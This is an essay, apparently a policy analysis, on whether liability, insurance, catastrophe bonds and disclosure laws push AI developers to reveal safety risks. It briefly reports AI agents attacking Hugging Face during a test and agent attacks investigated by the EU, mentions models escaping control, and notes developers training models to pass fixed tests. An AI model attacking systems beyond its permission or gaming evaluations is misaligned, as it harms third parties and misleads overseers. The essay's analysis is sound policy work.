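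Deployers in Tsoy's model know how much safety training the developer did, so the developer can't hide it. In reality, the developer would have to prove how safe its AI is. It would have good reason to do so, because deployers pay more for fewer accidents. That reason doesn't extend to disasters that cost deployers nothing, and the model leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency would lose almost nothing if its AI helped somebody make a weapon, unless a court or regulator made the agency pay.

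### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer's own decisions can show how much support it expects from customers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing increasingly dangerous models, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 because of competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A week before the change, in Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026), Dario Amodei discussed the problem of balancing safety against commercial pressure.

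If Anthropic had expected customers to wait during a pause, or to reward it for pausing, a rival's progress would have threatened it less. Anthropic may have had other worries too. A developer that pauses alone could also lose investors and researchers, and its pause may do little for third parties if a less careful company builds the same model.

The company still held this view of competition later in the year. According to thezvi's reading of its stock-market filing, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. It also claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI.

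Anthropic was prepared to lose some sales to protect third parties when it introduced data retention in June. It expected customers to dislike the policy and feared that competitors wouldn't follow. A pause was a bigger commercial risk, because Anthropic could have lost every customer who wanted the newest model.

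## Liability, insurance and disclosure laws where customers do not press

Customers who don't care about strangers may still worry that strangers will sue them. If a business has to compensate people injured by a product it builds on an AI model, a dangerous model costs it more, so it has a selfish reason to ask about the danger before it buys.

### Making others' harm the buyer's cost

Let λ (lambda) be the share of the harm to outsiders that the buyer has to pay for. She loses λh herself, and the victims are left with (1 − λ)h, which she weighs at α. She will therefore pay

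v − s − λh − α(1 − λ)h.

The earlier threshold still holds if we replace α with λ + α(1 − λ). With harm spread evenly between $0 and $100, the cut-off becomes

t = 100 − 2c/(λ + α(1 − λ)).

The table shows the share of sellers that disclose when disclosure costs $5.

| Share of the harm the buyer pays (λ) | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 50% |
| 0.1 | none | 47% | 64% |
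| 0.25 | 60% | 69% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 82% | 83% |

Once buyers pay for half of the harm, it hardly matters how much they care about strangers. But the share they pay, λ, can be small even if victims are legally entitled to full compensation, because victims have to find out what hurt them, sue and win. If they trace the harm to its source in half of cases, win half of those and recover 80% of their losses when they win, λ is only 0.2.

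Whether liability encourages disclosure also depends on who pays. A developer that compensates victims directly pays them the same amount whether or not it told its customers about the danger, so it has a reason to make the model safer but no reason to disclose how safe it is. Liability encourages disclosure when it falls on someone who decides whether to deal with the developer, such as a deployer or an insurer.

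### What outsiders can claim in Europe

The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI systems. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the new rules into national law. The rules cover products that reach the market after that date, and earlier ones stay under the 1985 directive. Victims have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anybody was careless.

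Under the text published by the Council of the EU, any natural person who suffers damage can claim, whether or not they bought the product, and no contract can take that right away. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable for injuries even if it did nothing wrong. The business can try to recover the money from the developer afterwards, but it has good reason to ask about the model before selling the agent.

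The directive leaves out much of the harm that AI might do to outsiders:

- Companies can't claim. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, an injured patient might have a case, but the hospital doesn't.
- Lost money alone doesn't count, and neither does a breach of privacy. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and ActuIA notes that the directive doesn't cover such losses.
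- A manufacturer escapes liability if it never put the product on the market or into service. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test, would probably have no claim for this reason as well as the first.
- The product has to be defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect, but courts have yet to decide whether a model is defective because it helped a criminal.

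National laws will also differ. Inside Privacy reports that most of the countries it surveyed in June kept a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but Finland's draft didn't. In October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain as still at an early stage. Italy has gone further than the directive. A decree in force since 30 September lets anyone harmed by an AI system sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

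The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new law, which one of the Greens wanted to cover testing and development. A centre-right member replied that the AI Act is enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) traces the renewed debate to recent incidents involving AI agents. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework that would apply to companies, including OpenAI, whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

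### What outsiders can claim in America

The United States has no federal law on liability for AI, so victims rely mostly on state law. American courts have long let injured bystanders sue the maker of a defective product, but they haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes suits by seven families who accused chatbots of inducing psychosis and encouraging suicide. These cases are mostly about harm to users, so we can learn little from them about what a bystander could recover.

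A victim can also sue for negligence, which requires showing that the developer or deployer failed to take reasonable care. Following common practice isn't always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court reasoned that a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer that skips a cheap safety test could likewise be found negligent, even if its rivals skip it too.

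When a criminal uses a model to hurt somebody, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. This argument often works unless the crime was foreseeable. It is harder for a defendant to blame the AI system itself. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, so a deployer there can't escape a claim merely because nobody told its agent to break into a database.

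### Indemnities and insurance

Contracts can move these costs to somebody else. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. This is the kind of warranty Grossman described, and developers offered it because customers feared being sued. The promises don't cover injuries or cyberattacks. For those, developers' standard terms have typically capped what the developer owes its customer at about a year's fees, and customers often have to cover claims that arise from their own products.

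These terms leave λ with the deployer, which is good for disclosure. If developers promised to pay for every injury, deployers would have no selfish reason to ask about the danger. But a developer with a safe model could make that promise cheaply, and deployers might distrust one that refused, so deployers could learn something about a model's safety from whether its developer made the promise.

Insurance can also weaken a deployer's interest in choosing safer models. A deployer that pays the same premium whichever model it uses will ignore differences in how dangerous they are. An insurer that charges more for dangerous models restores that interest, and it has experts who can read a system card.

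Some insurers have chosen not to cover AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional errors. An uninsured deployer bears the loss itself, so exclusions could give it more reason to investigate a model's dangers. But many deployers are too small to compensate victims without insurance.

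### Losses too large to pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that firms take too little care to prevent harm they couldn't fully pay for, because they can't lose more than they own. They also have little reason to insure themselves fully, since part of the premium would cover losses they could otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a one in a thousand risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can expect to pay only $50 million, or 5% of that. A measure that halved the damage to $500 billion would save the developer nothing, because the damage would still bankrupt it.

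The liability rule can determine whether a developer takes a precaution. Suppose the developer could halve the probability of the disaster by spending $30 million a year. If it is liable for all harm regardless of care, halving the probability saves it only $25 million, so it won't spend the money. If it is liable only when negligent, and courts would treat the measure as reasonable care, spending the money frees it from liability and saves the full $50 million. A negligence rule can therefore work better for firms that can't pay, as Shavell found, but only if courts can tell which precautions were reasonable, which requires knowing what developers' tests revealed.

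Deployers are in a weaker position than developers. A travel agency with $10 million in assets could pay at most a hundred-thousandth of a $1 trillion loss, even if a court held it wholly responsible. In the formula, λ for that disaster would be at most 0.00001. Liability could not be enforced at all after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. So liability works best for ordinary accidents and does almost nothing to make deployers ask about catastrophic risks.

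### Bonds against catastrophe

Governments can require firms to arrange cover for harm they couldn't pay for themselves. Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Victims get paid quickly up to the cap, but an accident can do more damage than the cap covers.

AI Frontiers argues that ordinary insurers can't cover extreme AI risks, because they have no past losses to base prices on and the losses from one disaster could exceed any single insurer's capital. It proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and the developer pays them interest. If a defined disaster occurs, the fund compensates the victims and the investors lose their money.

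The interest has to be high because nobody knows the risk. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose 2% of the fund in an average year and demand another four to six times that for taking the risk, so the developer would pay 10–14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million, the $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350–500 million. California's disclosure law counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, so the fund would cover at most half of the smallest such loss. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

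The proposal may do more for disclosure than for compensation. Developers would have to publish measures of risk and undergo outside audits, and each developer's rate would depend on an independent index of its safety practices. Investors, unlike most customers, would lose money if they misread the results. But the reward for disclosing would be modest at first. If a developer with $100 million of cover cut its rate from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year, far less than the $50 million that disclosure cost a developer in the earlier example. Unless regulators made the bonds compulsory, a developer with something to hide could choose not to issue any.

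The bonds also need a clear definition of disaster. Waiting for a court to assign blame is accurate but slow. Paying out when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources, is faster but may miss the disasters that matter. The fund could also pay out when losses across the industry pass a certain level, but then careful developers would share the cost of losses caused by careless ones.

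### When documents become evidence

Liability can also discourage disclosure, because published test results can help a plaintiff. If a developer reports in a system card that its model gave useful help with a cyberattack, it will struggle to argue later that such an attack was unforeseeable. Results showing that a model gave no such help would be safer to publish, but developers with the most dangerous models have the fewest of these results.

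Fear of lawsuits raises c, the cost of disclosure. When α, buyers' concern about harm, is 0.2 and c is $5, half of sellers disclose. Making buyers pay for a quarter of the harm raises the share to 75%. But if fear of lawsuits also doubles c to $10, the share falls back to 50%, and if c reaches $20, no sellers disclose. Liability increases disclosure only if it raises α by a larger proportion than it raises c.

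Shen and colleagues describe this problem in a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A developer that complies may give copyright owners grounds to sue, so it may prefer the smaller penalty for not complying. Legal 500 also reports that lawyers increasingly reuse material from American cases in other countries.

Kierans and colleagues think careful documentation can reduce a developer's exposure to liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good risk management records can help a company in court. This is plausible for negligence, where the developer needs to prove that it took care. Documentation helps less when liability doesn't depend on care. It also helps only if the developer acted on what it found, since a record of an ignored warning is worse than no record. A developer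 that expects to ignore bad news might therefore decide not to run the test.

The EU directive makes concealment riskier once a case reaches court. If a victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. Judges must therefore draw an unfavourable inference from silence, much as Grossman's apple buyers did. Failing to test for a defect is no defence either, because the exemption for undiscoverable defects depends on the state of scientific knowledge, not on what the developer knew.

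According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany's version also lets courts order suppliers and software providers outside the case to disclose evidence, though these companies can refuse in order to protect trade secrets, and their refusal doesn't count against the product. So a victim who sues a deployer may be able to obtain the developer's test results. But none of this helps people learn about a danger before it hurts somebody. Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't make a defective product safe by listing its possible side effects, so a candid system card won't protect a developer in court.

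### What disclosure laws require

Lawmakers can also require developers to disclose, regardless of what their customers want. In the United States, the states have moved first, with measures such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. The EU's AI Act has similar aims but has developers give most of the information to officials.

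| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of similar models | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic risk assessments with each new model | Information about safety protocols | Little about catastrophic risk; the Commission's AI Office oversees the assessments |
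| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to officials | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

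SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. Developers must also explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and summarize for the state the risks from using models internally. Business customers negotiating with Anthropic showed little interest in any of these subjects.

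The fines are small compared with what disclosure might cost. A developer that expected to lose $50 million by honestly reporting a dangerous result would lose far less if it hid the result and paid a $1 million fine. The EU can impose much larger fines. A fine of 3% of the roughly $33 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act, but Mondaq describes the delays as applying to high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices, not to the rules for the most powerful models.

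Federal policy is less settled. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing government lawyers to challenge state AI laws. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts to override those laws is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would have set federal rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports while stopping states from adding their own. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now proposes to let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but her Republican co-sponsor hasn't accepted the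 changes.

### Reports that customers ignore

A law can force developers to disclose the harm their products do, but it can't make customers care. In the earlier example, a silent developer gained nothing by cutting its product's harm from $100 to $60. If α is 0.2 and the law forces the developer to disclose both figures, the improvement raises the product's price by $8. If customers don't read the report, the developer again gains nothing from the improvement and has still paid for the disclosure.

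Investors also read companies' disclosures. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett studied a rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that required companies on American stock markets to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. A government agency already published those records on its website, so the rule revealed nothing new but made the records more visible to investors.

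The researchers compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners didn't. The rule reduced citations for safety violations by 11% and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity also fell slightly, as we would expect if the mines spent more effort on safety. Mine owners report injuries themselves and might have become more reluctant to do so. But government inspectors issue the citations, so under-reporting is unlikely to explain the whole result.

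People who buy coal or gravel have little reason to study miners' injuries, and the evidence suggested that investors were a likely cause of the change. The risks AI developers pose to outsiders might get similar attention if companies had to report them to shareholders. But mines have accidents every year, and inspectors count their violations in a standard way. AI developers mostly run their own tests, and a developer could go years without a catastrophe while the risk grew.

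Shen and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from food labels. In 1994, American officials tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Officials later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A law on sesame, which can cause severe allergic reactions, led companies to list it more often, because they were less likely to be punished for listing it unnecessarily than for leaving it out.

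They expect similar evasions from AI developers, such as describing training data as "publicly available online content". AB 2013 doesn't assign any agency to enforce it. It would probably be enforced through another California law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Even a clear and accurate report won't help customers choose if every good model has the same defect.

The article is about training data, not catastrophic risk. SB 53 avoids some of these faults by naming an enforcer and allowing larger fines. But the comparison with mines suggests that if customers won't read the results, a disclosure law needs independently checked figures, presented so that companies are easy to compare, and readers with power over the company.

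### Readers with power over a developer

Investors have that power, but they learn less from the general warnings in Anthropic's stock-market filing than they did from the mine owners' counts of violations. Because investors can lose only what they put in, they will probably respond more to a danger that could bring lawsuits or a government ban than to one that would cause far more damage than the company could pay for. Investors who own shares in the whole economy have more reason to worry, because a disaster would also damage their other companies.

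Employees often know about a danger before anyone outside does. A skilled researcher is harder to replace than a customer, and can refuse to work on a model or warn the authorities. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Republican legislator in Utah plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect employees who disclose problems and require companies to publish safety protocols. But employees may own shares in the developer, and those most worried about the danger may leave, so those who remain could be less inclined to object.

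Insurers have a direct interest in accurate information about the risks they cover, but only for losses up to the policy limit, and they have no such interest in the risks they exclude. Italy's rule that victims can sue insurers directly should make insurers more careful about which AI companies they cover.

Regulators are the only audience here whose job includes protecting people with no connection to the developer. They can demand information that developers would never publish, and can sometimes stop a product from being sold. The European Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks by their agents. But Shen and colleagues warn that government agencies have few AI experts, and a regulator that can't understand a test result is no better placed than a customer who can't. Some American campaigners also want the government to have the power to halt deployment of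 catastrophically risky models, because a regulator that can only read reports has to rely on others to act on them.

### The case against mandates

Industry groups object to the cost of disclosure laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told Keith's panel that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. His association estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It covers all state AI laws, not only disclosure laws. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would cover only developers of very large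 models, so neither would burden many small businesses.

A better objection is that mandates produce boilerplate. A developer can satisfy a vague rule with pages of general assurances, and its lawyers will prefer them to specific admissions. A stricter rule that makes developers publish every test they run may lead them to run fewer tests. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring particular tests, but a fixed list soon becomes outdated, and developers may train their models to pass it.

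Disclosure can also help attackers. Criminals can learn how to get around a model's safeguards from a report that explains exactly how testers did it, and which model to steal from a report that names the most capable one for hacking. SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers can misuse that permission to hide embarrassing results, but they have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Officials or auditors could use that version to check whether the missing passage would have helped an attacker.
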